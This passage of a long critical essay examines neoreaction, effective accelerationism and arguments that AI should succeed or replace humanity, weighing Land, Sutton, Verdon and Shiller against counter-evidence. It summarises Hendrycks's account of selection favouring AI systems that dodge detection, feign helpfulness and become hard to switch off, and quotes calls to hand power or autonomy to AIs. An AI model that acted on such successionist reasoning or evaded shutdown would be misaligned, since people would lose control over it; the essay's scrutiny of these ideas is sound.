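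Most people are more like the nurse. The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, under 4% of the world's population, but Gallup's surveys suggest that about one adult in six would like to move to another country permanently. Many cannot, because no country they want to live in will admit them. Yarvin's examples of good undemocratic government include Dubai, where most residents are foreigners. For decades their right to stay depended on their employer, and many could not change jobs without the employer's permission.

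A company could also close the border. In *Reading Moldbug* (2015), a sympathetic account, Preinfarction notes that Yarvin mentions this objection, and wishes Yarvin had said more about it. The gap is serious because a state that holds its most productive residents captive can charge them more. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop skilled workers from leaving. Other states could threaten to punish a company that did the same, but they would then be enforcing a rule on a supposedly sovereign company. Land faces a similar difficulty in ŠUM's *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, because somebody would have to be strong enough to impose fragmentation.

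### Democracy as a brake on technocapital

Yarvin complains that democracy governs badly. Land objects that it holds capitalism back, and this objection ties neoreaction to machine supremacy. In a post that Neon Vagabond's *Re-accelerationism* reproduces, he calls neoreaction "Accelerationism with a flat tire". He sees the Cathedral as a brake that absorbs the wealth capitalism creates and uses it to grow, and he wants that brake removed. He writes that the guiding objective is a runaway process that nothing counteracts, which he equates with an "intelligence explosion".

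1. Left alone, technocapital would accelerate until it produced machines far more intelligent than people.
2. Democratic governments slow it down by taxing, regulating and redistributing.
3. Voters will never undo this, because of the ratchet.
4. Anyone who wants the machines should therefore want an end to democratic control.

Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* uses the Greek debt crisis to support the second step. Being in the euro let Greece borrow at nearly German interest rates, so its government got no warning that it was spending too much. Land thinks democracy removes such warnings everywhere, by letting people act as they like and then vote on the consequences. Greece did borrow too much, but investors set those interest rates, and they were lending their own and their clients' money.

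Economists have tested whether democracy slows growth. Countries often become democratic after a slump, so a simple comparison makes democracy look like the cause of a poor economy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, addressed this problem in two ways, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It compared countries that became democratic with others whose economies had been on a similar path. It also made use of regional waves of democratisation, such as Latin America's in the 1980s, in which some countries become democratic partly because their neighbours have. Both methods gave about the same result. A country that became democratic was about 20% richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, which is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

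Acemoglu and his colleagues also found that investment, schooling and health improved, whereas Hoppe and Land expect democracies to consume their capital. The estimate has weaknesses. A regional wave of democratization can bring other changes, such as the opening of trade in eastern Europe after 1989, and the average effect may differ greatly from the effect in any particular country.

Later work mostly supports the direction of the result but not its exact size. Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val (2019) corrected a statistical bias in the original method and found a larger effect. Markus Eberhardt (2022) let the effect differ between countries and found a smaller one. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of each country's lights at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%, so studies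 that rely on official figures probably overstate autocracies' growth.

Yarvin's preferred examples are Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai, which grew very fast, but he picked them after they had succeeded. Mobutu Sese Seko also ruled Zaire for three decades without serious opposition, and left it poorer than he found it. Alexander's *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) criticizes neoreactionary history on similar grounds. Neoreactionaries compare monarchies with "demotist" states, meaning all those that claim to rule in the people's name, a category that includes both Stalin's Soviet Union and Switzerland. Alexander also points out that kings fought many wars over succession, and that medieval Europe was far more violent than modern Europe.

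The leading AI companies grew up in the United States, under the institutions Land regards as the brake, so the record is awkward for him even if he says he cares about artificial intelligence and not national income. He has partly accepted this, telling Lê that neoreactionaries had once thought politics was destroying capitalism, and that now "we have LLMs" their despair looks "a bit overstated".

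The last step also wrongly equates democratic control with human control. Removing the voters would leave fewer people in charge, but humans would still have control. A sovereign company's chief executive and board could restrict AI more quickly than a parliament could if they thought it threatened their property. The other half of the programme, dividing the world into many small competing states, would weaken human control, because each state would fear that its rivals would build the machines first and none could stop the others. Land credits this kind of disunity with the birth of capitalism, and it is the part of neoreaction that best serves his purpose.

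### Neoreactionaries who want the brake

Neoreactionaries disagree about whether to remove the brake. Land follows the blogger Spandrell in dividing them into three factions. Religious traditionalists want the state to uphold God's law, ethno-nationalists want it to belong to one people, and techno-commercialists, including Land, want competition between states and companies to decide. The first two factions blame the Cathedral for letting modern life get out of control, and Land describes their complaint as "You let this monster off the leash and now you can't stop it".

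Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2013 that the economy has to serve something beyond itself. Land replied in a post that tools have been taking over from their users throughout modern history, and that the alternative is to keep people stupid. *Of Machines and Monkeys* responds to that post. Anissimov's view does not depend on monarchism or any other neoreactionary belief, and a social democrat who wants to tax automation to pay for hospitals would agree with him on this point.

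Land eventually suggested that techno-commercialists were not reactionaries and should go their own way. If he is right, most people who oppose democracy to restore an older society have no reason to welcome machine supremacy and good reason to fear it. First Things, a religious magazine, reviewed *Xenosystems* with interest but rejected its fatalism, arguing that people remain morally responsible for what they do with markets and machines.

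Neon Vagabond, a website by an accelerationist, argues that Land is wrong about what slows capitalism down. Nationalists who want to close borders and bring back factory jobs are also trying to slow it, so on this account the political right, including most neoreactionaries, is as much a part of the Human Security System as the left is.

### Race and heredity

Land's writing from this period is racist in the ordinary sense of the word. He mostly endorses what supporters call "human biodiversity", the belief that races and peoples differ in intelligence and character because of heredity. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he says that stereotypes "generally have high statistical truth-value", and suggests that "generations of dysgenic pressure" have made poor white Southerners less intelligent. He reports with approval a blogger's theory that north-western Europeans became individualists because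 the medieval Church stopped them from marrying their cousins, which changed the traits that evolution favoured. He treats opposition to racism as a religious dogma.

He is also contemptuous of white nationalists. "Identity politics is for losers", he writes, arguing that loyalty to one's race is a handicap in a modern economy. Wikipedia's article *Nick Land* quotes him as calling the alt-right "a very different beast" from neoreaction because the alt-right is populist and partly anti-capitalist. The same article says his work has explored scientific racism, eugenics and what he called "hyper-racism". In the post of that name, he predicted that clever people would increasingly marry each other, and that selection for space colonists would divide the species further.

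The evidence does not support his view of race. Intelligence is partly heritable within a population, but that does not show why two populations differ. If a gardener sows the same mixed seed in a bed of good soil and a bed of poor soil, the differences within each bed come from the seeds and the difference between the beds comes from the soil. In a 2012 review of research on intelligence, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues attributed the gap in test scores between black and white Americans to environment, and reported that it had narrowed by about a third of a standard deviation. A better version of the theory about cousin marriage comes from Jonathan Schulz and colleagues (2019), who found that peoples who had lived longer under the Western Church's marriage rules are more individualistic today. They attributed this to changes in families and culture, not genes.

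When Land calls equality a dogma, he misses that most people mean equal rights, which do not depend on equal ability. Few people think that slow learners should lose the vote or that fast learners should have two votes.

Scholars and critics disagree about how to classify Land. *The Silicon Ideology* calls neoreaction a neo-fascist ideology. Triple Ampersand describes Land as a "phrase-bank" for a far right that finds him useful but does not trust him. Fascists wanted mass movements and a strong nation, and Land wants neither, so the fascist label fits him poorly in that respect. The label works better as a warning about who would use his arguments.

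Land also uses heredity to argue for urgency. In a post that First Things discusses, he calls big cities "IQ shredders" because they attract clever people and then discourage them from having children. He concludes that "we need to convert the human species into auto-intelligenic robotized capital" before the supply of clever people runs out. But average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, while cities were growing quickly. Genes cannot change that fast, so better schooling and health must have outweighed any genetic loss, and the emergency Land describes does not exist.

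*The Dark Enlightenment* ends by dismissing the politics of race as trivial beside what Land calls the "bionic horizon", the point at which a population can no longer be distinguished from its technology. Lê, in an article that Collegium Wikia excerpts, says that this is where Land differs from white nationalists and libertarians. They think capitalism is good for people, or for some people, while Land thinks it is good because it makes people obsolete. Land follows the biologist John H. Campbell, who hoped that small elite groups would rewrite their own genes and leave *Homo sapiens* behind as a "living fossil". Land still ranks people by heredity, but adds a rank above every existing race.

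## Artificial intelligence as the next stage of evolution

Land's hope that a few people would leave *Homo sapiens* behind came from the biologist John Campbell. Other writers expect machines to succeed humans. They argue that life has grown more complex and more intelligent for some four billion years, and that artificial intelligence is the next step. They disagree about what drives this process and what will become of people, and one of the first writers to describe it wanted to stop it.

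### From Butler to Sutton

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius (The Marginalian, 2022). In his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he called the lever, the wedge and the pulley "the earliest primordial types of mechanical life". He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, and that many people already spent their lives tending them. He expected machines to treat people as people treat horses and cattle, kindly and for their own purposes. He ended by urging readers to destroy every machine, and added that if they could not, their servitude had already begun.

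Butler was partly joking. Two years later he argued in another letter that machines are extra limbs, which make their owners more powerful. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, traces the comparison between living things and technology back to 1860, when the American botanist Asa Gray imagined one boat giving rise to others.

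The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution was heading toward a final goal. *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared in 1955, after his death, because his superiors had refused to let him publish it. He held that matter tends to arrange itself in more complex forms and that consciousness grows with complexity. He believed that human thought now formed a layer around the planet, the noosphere. He expected this layer to draw together until all minds met at an Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He thought radio and computers were helping to bring minds together, but he expected the union to make people more fully themselves, not to replace them with machines. In a scathing 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that Teilhard used words like "energy" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority.

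Hans Moravec, the roboticist from whom Land took the comparison of humans with clay, expected machines to replace people, but as their heirs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a passage in which he called them "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". In *Robot* (1999) he hoped people would first have a comfortable retirement, paid for by taxes on robot companies. He also estimated that a computer would need to perform around 100 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He got this figure by taking a rough estimate of the computing needed to do the retina's work and multiplying it by 75,000, because the brain is about that many times heavier. Graphics cards for home computers came close to that speed in the early 2020s, about when he expected, though speed alone does not make a machine intelligent.

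Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to evolve artificial brains in hardware, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, would kill billions of people. He divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would kill the Cosmists to prevent it. He sided with the Cosmists, though he admitted he was torn, and accepted that artilects might exterminate humanity. But if the Terrans could win, artilects are not an inevitable next stage of evolution, and the Cosmists would have to show that building them is worth the risk to people who never agreed to it.

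The best-known advocate is probably Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by rewarding them for good results. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a history that runs from dust to stars and planets, then to life, and now to designed beings. In his account, plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers can understand and change what they make, and Sutton expects AIs to design further AIs. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles in February 2026, he presented AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said he wanted people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In September 2025 he had told a conference in Shanghai that certain people and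 organisations were stoking fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

Other prominent technologists have expressed similar views. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds comfort in being "a tiny part of a much grander scheme" that leads the universe towards higher complexity. Hendrycks also repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's report that Google's co-founder Larry Page considers digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

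### The physics of effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, who worked in physics and quantum computing before he helped found e/acc, tried to derive this evolutionary story from thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he wrote as Beff Jezos with another anonymous user, argues that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They regard life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this, and conclude that accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe".

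In the same list, they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and say that intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars. So they welcome nonhuman successors, though they do not say how much control people would keep. In a post that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reproduces, Verdon wrote, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

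The physics comes from Jeremy England, who published it while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He started from the fact that the more heat a process releases into its surroundings, the less likely it is to run backwards. The physicist Gavin Crooks had given an exact equation for this in 1999. Billiard balls, for example, slow down because friction turns their motion into heat. For a shot to run in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all that heat by pushing the balls in exactly the right directions, which is possible in principle but extremely unlikely.

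*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) uses the same reasoning to calculate the least heat that something must release when it copies itself. The minimum is higher if it copies itself quickly or the copies last a long time, because both make the process harder to undo. For the bacterium *E. coli*, the minimum is about 85 units of heat for each link in its proteins, and the actual figure is about 220. England also calculated the minimum for RNA and DNA if each copied itself once an hour. RNA, which falls apart within years, would have to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction provides about 10. DNA lasts much longer and would have to release at least 16, so it could not copy itself that fast by the same reaction.

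These are minimum amounts of heat, and nothing in the calculation implies an advantage to releasing more. England was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes, and he took its closeness to the minimum as a sign that it is well adapted.

Even this result applies less widely than many readers supposed. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) extends England's formula from one copy to a population of n. If each copy multiplies at a rate g and reverts to its original ingredients at a rate δ, the heat per copy must be at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. The second term grows without limit as the population grows, but a real organism releases a finite amount of heat, so Kolchinsky concludes that no organism can have both rates fixed. Dead bacteria break down into waste, not back into the sugar they ate, and the physics of copying sets no universal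 limit on how fast that happens.

Verdon's notes rely more on a second paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered matter that an outside force keeps pushing, such as molecules in flickering light. They asked which of two arrangements, A or B, the matter is more likely to reach, and derived a formula with four terms:

ln(chance of A / chance of B) = difference in disorder + difference in ease of return + difference in average heat released − difference in how much that heat fluctuates

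The word "exponentially" comes from the third term. If reaching A releases 10 more units of heat on average than reaching B, and everything else is equal, A is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as B. But if the fluctuation term for A is also 12 units larger, B becomes about seven times as likely as A. Perunov and colleagues say that the most likely outcome need not release the most heat. Much of the heat in a driven system comes from cyclical motion that builds nothing.

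They demonstrated the effect with a single particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. When they raised and lowered the left-hand barrier and the energy of the left-hand state together, the particle hopped left more often, and those hops released heat. With barriers ten times the thermal energy, it would go left about 27 times as often as right. This bias towards dissipation needs no reproduction or natural selection, but the model is far from a theory of civilisation.

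*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, accepts the theory's mathematics but finds that it predicts very little about life. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does bare soil. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, yet nothing lives there. Predicting whether a planet will develop life would still require studying its chemistry in detail. The theory also assumes an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has none, so the theory cannot be used to identify a goal for the universe.

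Even if matter did tend to dissipate energy as fast as possible, that would be no reason to want more dissipation. A wildfire releases a forest's energy faster than the animals living there do. A civilisation with a fixed store of fuel produces about the same total heat whether it burns the fuel in a hundred years or a thousand, but most people would prefer the thousand years. Jezos and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by switching between two words, writing that the universe converts free energy to entropy in some sentences and to "utility" in others. People do want utility, but it does not appear in England's equations. Medawar's complaint about Teilhard applies here too.

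People can defend effective accelerationism without its argument from physics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* connects the movement with older hopes for mind uploading, biotechnology and settling space. Many people want those things for ordinary reasons, but anyone who relies on those reasons would have to argue for each goal by its likely effects.

### Whether life has a direction

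Without its borrowed physics, the case for welcoming AI as evolution's next stage has three premises:

1. Over its history, life has tended towards greater complexity or intelligence.
2. Artificial intelligence continues this tendency.
3. Whatever continues the tendency is good, or nobody can resist it.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent much of his career attacking the first. In *Full House* (1996) he imagined a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him going the other way. Life began near a similar limit, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live by itself, so random changes could only spread towards greater complexity. A random walker who starts at a wall will on average be about 8 steps from it after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000, even though no step favours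 either direction.

Gould's account explains why most organisms stayed simple. Bacteria still vastly outnumber all other organisms and outweigh all animals by about 35 to 1. Many lineages have also become simpler. Cave fish have lost their eyes, and some parasitic barnacles have been reduced to little more than an egg sac with roots. In the early 1990s the biologist Daniel McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found about as many decreases in complexity as increases.

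The best reply is that evolution has made some kinds of progress repeatedly. Large brains evolved separately in apes, dolphins and crows, and eyes evolved dozens of times. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues from such cases that something like human intelligence was bound to appear. Predators and prey also drive one another to improve, which Gould's random walk leaves out. A defender of the first premise may not need to show a push towards complexity, because even on Gould's account the most complex organisms alive have become more complex over time.

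That seems right, so the first premise is true in a weak form, as a description of the leading edge. It supports the second and third premises less than it appears to. More than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, and intelligence does not explain all of those extinctions. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago killed the large dinosaurs and spared some small mammals, probably because they could shelter underground and needed little food. Natural selection also has no foresight, so it can favour tumour cells that multiply faster than their neighbours even though they die with the body they kill.

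### Evolution as a warning

Sutton's own account raises a problem for the second premise. If AI marks the change from replication to design, it replaces natural selection rather than continuing it. A designer can imagine a result, decide against it and try another. Unlike human evolution, which nobody chose, AI development depends on companies deciding what to train and when to release it, and they cannot assign responsibility for those decisions to nature.

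Sutton might answer that parents who choose to have children still don't choose who those children become. In another remark from *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he says that people guide and teach children without treating them as machines to control. Patel accepted the comparison but argued that good parents, though they don't plan their children's careers, try to raise people who are honest and won't go along with something harmful. He also pointed out that the Nazis were human, so kinship is no reason to hand over power. Sutton asked in reply whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it but thought, reasonably, that parents can teach honesty without settling that question.

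Today's AI systems fall somewhere between design and evolution. Engineers choose the training method, but the training process sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on such systems because they meet its three conditions: they differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He gives web browsers as an example of selection without DNA, since Internet Explorer died out and other browsers copied Chrome.

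He expects the winners to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they mean to. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, and a gene for sparing those cubs would soon die out. Among AIs, a program told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The law-abiding program will usually earn its owner less, and rivals will copy the other. People will also find it harder to switch off systems that have become indispensable. If AIs design their own successors, many generations could pass within a human lifetime, with few people checking them.

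Hendrycks and the e/acc notes both cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of a set of programs leave one copy of themselves a day and half leave two, for an average of 1.5. The next day two thirds are of the faster kind, and the average is 1.67. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that societies should encourage variety and competition. Hendrycks finds the theorem worrying because the arithmetic is the same whether the faster program is a medical assistant or a computer virus. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about the movement's "blind faith in markets". "Blind" is a little unfair, since the notes do give a reason for distrusting planners, but markets can reward harmful products, just as natural selection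 can favor harmful programs.

Hendrycks may underrate how much people control the selection of AI systems. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and within a few generations some wagged their tails at their keepers. AI companies also discard models that misbehave, and customers have reasons to prefer obedient ones. Hendrycks answers that people can select only for traits they notice, so they may end up with systems that merely appear helpful. He also argues that breeders shape foxes because they decide which ones mate, a power that AI developers could lose. The fox experiment shows that selection can produce docile animals when people control it, so it supports his advice to limit competition more than it supports leaving AI to evolve.

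He also argues that evolution would be bad for the AIs. Animals have put enormous effort into claws, shells and poisons, often without being better off than their ancestors, and competing machines could trap themselves in the same way. Even someone who cares only about filling the galaxies with intelligence, he says, has little reason to hurry. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. A ten-year delay would lose about one part in 500 million, so on those terms the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of ruining the future by more than that.

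### From what happens to what is good

The claim that whatever continues the trend is good faces a problem David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morals describe how things are, then suddenly begin to say how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Facts about evolution support a conclusion about what to do only when combined with a claim about value.

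Sutton or Verdon could argue that whatever the universe tends to produce is good. By that standard, smallpox was good while it was spreading, and so is the cold, evenly mixed universe that many physicists expect at the end. A reader commenting on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her nutrients should return to the soil. Sutton or Verdon could instead argue that intelligence is good, so more of it is better. This is a serious view, and it may justify caring about an AI successor if the successor's life is worth something. But the argument then depends on the value of intelligence, and the four billion years of evolution add nothing to it.

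Darwin's friend Thomas Huxley had reached much the same conclusion by 1893, when he told an audience in Oxford that societies make moral progress by fighting the evolutionary process that made them. People built hospitals, for example, to treat patients who would have died under natural selection.

Jezos and bayeslord reply that if every species had feared evolutionary forks, humans would never have existed. This argument has some force against people who object to any change in the human species. But earlier species could not choose whether to evolve, and people are glad that humans exist partly because they are human themselves. A fork also does not have to end with one species replacing another. The human and chimpanzee lines split several million years ago and both survived, though chimpanzees now depend on human restraint.

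They also predict that concern for the human form will one day look like the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Astronomers showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, but their discovery did not make earthquakes matter less to the people in them. Sutton similarly asks Patel to consider succession from "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used that phrase to mean that one individual's good counts as much as another's. That is a reason to count the good of AIs, if they can be well or badly off, but not a reason to stop counting the good of humans.

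### Whether anyone could resist

Sutton argues separately that succession will happen whether or not it is good. He told Patel that no government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AIs or AI-enhanced people. Patel agreed with all four steps.

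The second and third have become hard to doubt, since machines already outperform specialists at a growing range of intellectual work. The first is true but proves less than Sutton wants. There is no world government to forbid human cloning, yet decades after Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Restraint would be much harder with AI, which is far more profitable and has more military uses, but it would require fewer parties to agree than Sutton implies. In the mid-2020s, one Taiwanese manufacturer made almost all the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines from one Dutch company.

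The fourth step of Sutton's argument is plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large, as it is between people and chimpanzees. Among humans, intelligence and power are only weakly linked. For example, the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. A much more intelligent machine might still do as its owners ask, if they had managed to give it goals that led it to do so. Sutton's conclusion also covers enhanced humans, who might remain in charge for a long time, so machine supremacy does not follow even if he is right.

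The early e/acc manifesto that Studio Dirt quotes goes further and describes an engine that "cannot be stopped". Anyone who believes this and still urges people to accelerate faces the same dilemma as Land. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, someone falling out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to the movement's slogan "accelerate or die" because it leaves out every option in between. Governments, for example, have regulated aircraft and medicines for generations without halting either industry.

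People who find the story convincing may have other motives for believing it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that it appeals to people who build AI while knowing its dangers, because it presents them as heroes. A commenter replied that one could explain the spread of worries about AI safety the same way, and that it is better to answer an opponent's arguments first. The commenter is right, because an idea can be both comforting and true.

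Sutton's politics are hard to reconcile with the idea that machine supremacy is inevitable. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said at a 2023 debate that it might one day be desirable, or even necessary, to give advanced AIs autonomy. In his 2026 talk, he wanted AIs and people to cooperate without central control, as he thinks people should with one another. Cooperation between people depends partly on their ability to resist each other, and under machine supremacy people would be the weaker party. Hume argued in 1751 that if humans lived among rational creatures too weak to make their resentment felt, humans should treat them gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice.

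Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. If he means this, he needs to offer people a way to refuse, and they will have to use it while the machines still can't proceed without their permission.

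## Arguments that human replacement would be good

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Predicting that AI will replace humanity does not show that this would be good or acceptable, so successionists need a moral argument, and a few philosophers have tried to offer one. Outsiders often call successionists posthumanists, which is confusing because the best-known academic posthumanists have never called for human extinction.

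### Kinds of posthumanism

Donna Haraway, Rosi Braidotti and Katherine Hayles criticise the idea that humans are masters of everything else. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), Haraway used the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, to attack sharp divisions between humans and animals, people and machines, and men and women. She later rejected the label "posthumanist" and wrote about how people and dogs shape one another. In *The Posthuman* (2013), Braidotti argues that the "Man" whom European humanists took as the measure of all things was in practice a healthy white European male, and that this ideal helped to justify the mistreatment of everyone else. She wants people to give up mastery over other living things, a proposal that assumes people will continue to exist.

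Hayles wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly against replacement. Hans Moravec's proposal to move human minds into computers struck her as a nightmare. Moravec assumed that a mind is a pattern of information that can exist without its body. Hayles traces this assumption through the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, and rejects it because human thinking depends on having a body. When she says that people have become posthuman, she means that the idea of a person as an independent owner of himself, which she says only ever fitted a wealthy few, has lost its influence.

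Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives, sharper minds and new senses. Many of them would regard human extinction as a disaster because it would stop people from becoming something better. But as the philosopher Émile Torres points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), some define "human" so broadly that it could include AI. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count nonbiological descendants as human if they matter morally as much as people do. On definitions like these, an AI could kill everyone alive without causing human extinction, so people who agree that humanity must survive may disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* must.

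David Roden, a British philosopher, thinks nobody can say in advance whether posthumans would be good or bad. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he describes a network he calls the Wide Human, made up of people and everything that exists to serve their purposes, from crops to computers. A factory robot belongs to this network, but its descendants would be posthuman if they could maintain themselves and pursue their own ends outside it. Roden argues that human minds are a poor guide to what such beings might think or value, so people could only judge them by meeting them. He concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans, or becoming them, to find out.

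Curiosity is a weak reason to run an experiment that may be impossible to stop. Roden's argument is also a problem for successionists, because if people cannot judge posthumans in advance, nobody can promise that they will be an improvement.

### Shiller's argument from better lives

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, does make that promise and is unusually clear about what it depends on.

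1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
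4. Artificial beings would get more well-being out of the same land, energy and materials than humans do.

Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to its artificial successors. He imagines people dying out gradually, with each generation having fewer children and the last people having artificial beings for company. He rules out force and suicide. He says only that stepping aside would be the "good and decent thing", and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

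The moral case depends mostly on the third premise, which Shiller defends with a puzzle that Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government can either conserve its resources or use them up. Its choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, different people will be alive depending on what it chose. Suppose that using up the resources leads to people who live at level 40 on some scale of well-being, while conservation would have led to different people at level 80. Using up the resources does not make anyone at level 40 worse off, since they would otherwise not exist. Most people still think it is wrong. Shiller infers that the wrong lies in choosing the worse-off population, and that there is an equal reason to choose a better-off one. If artificial beings would live at level 800, the same reasoning favours them.

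Shiller's inference is open to doubt. People may have a duty to leave a decent world to whoever comes next without having a duty to decide what kind of creature that will be. Jan Narveson, one of the philosophers Torres discusses, thinks there is nothing bad about people choosing to have no children, even if the species ends, because the choice harms nobody. On his view, a painless extinction might be no loss, but declining to create the artificial beings would harm nobody either, so Shiller's main reason for replacement would no longer hold.

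The second premise looks less plausible than it did in 2017. Shiller wrote as if makers would pick each trait, but companies now train AI systems largely on human writing, which includes plenty of cruelty and prejudice, and can influence the resulting character only indirectly. The fourth premise is a guess about future hardware. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a single advanced AI chip draws several hundred. But a person in a rich country uses several thousand watts once heating, transport and industry are included, so artificial lives could use less energy.

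Shiller argues that creating artificial beings from scratch will probably be easier than improving humans, whose bodies did not evolve to be repaired. To people who value humans for the variety they add to the world, he answers that artificial beings could vary more, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. By conceding this, he almost gives up on extinction and is left with the question of how much of the Earth humans should keep. The people already living there have a claim to it that beings not yet created do not.

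In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life, to end the suffering in nature. Some readers will take this as a sign that a premise must be wrong. He allows for that response and says sceptics should use the argument to decide which of his assumptions to reject.

### Whether the successors would feel anything

Most sceptics would first question whether artificial minds could be conscious. Shiller notes that engineers are copying the functions of neurons with increasing success, and that people already attribute experiences to animals whose behaviour and brains resemble their own. He does not try to prove that artificial minds could have experiences. He grants that something might act exactly like a person and feel nothing, and calls it reasonable to think that nobody could ever tell.

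The comparison with animals works badly for language models. A dog doesn't learn from books that yelping suggests pain, but a model trained on billions of human sentences can describe grief fluently whether or not it feels any, so its descriptions are poor evidence of feeling. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead checked AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that broadcasts information to the rest of the mind. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Because the theories conflict, a future machine could qualify as conscious under one and not under another.

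If the successors felt nothing, replacement would end all human well-being and create none. A determined successionist might accept that risk. Suppose an artificial population would have ten times as much well-being as the human one if it is conscious, and none if it is not. Replacement then has the higher expected well-being whenever the chance of consciousness is above 10%. Someone who cared only about expected well-being would choose replacement at 11%, despite an 89% chance that nobody would be left who feels anything.

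Few people would take this bet, and they can refuse it without disputing the arithmetic, because they could delay the decision. People could make a few artificial minds and study them for a century while human life continues. Waiting would give up a small part of the possible gain, but if people were replaced by mistake, nobody would be left to notice.

### Partiality to one's own kind

Even if the machines were conscious and happy, people might be entitled to prefer that humanity continue. Shiller treats this preference, usually called speciesism, as a bias like favouring one's own race or sex. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Larry Page of Google accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over.

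The charge is fair against someone who would torture a conscious machine because it is not human, but it is less convincing against someone who wants human grandchildren. Parents may spend money on their own child that would do more good for a stranger's child, though they may not rob the stranger to do it. Preferring a human future also differs from racism, because racists deny real people what they are owed, while someone with this preference takes nothing from artificial beings that do not exist.

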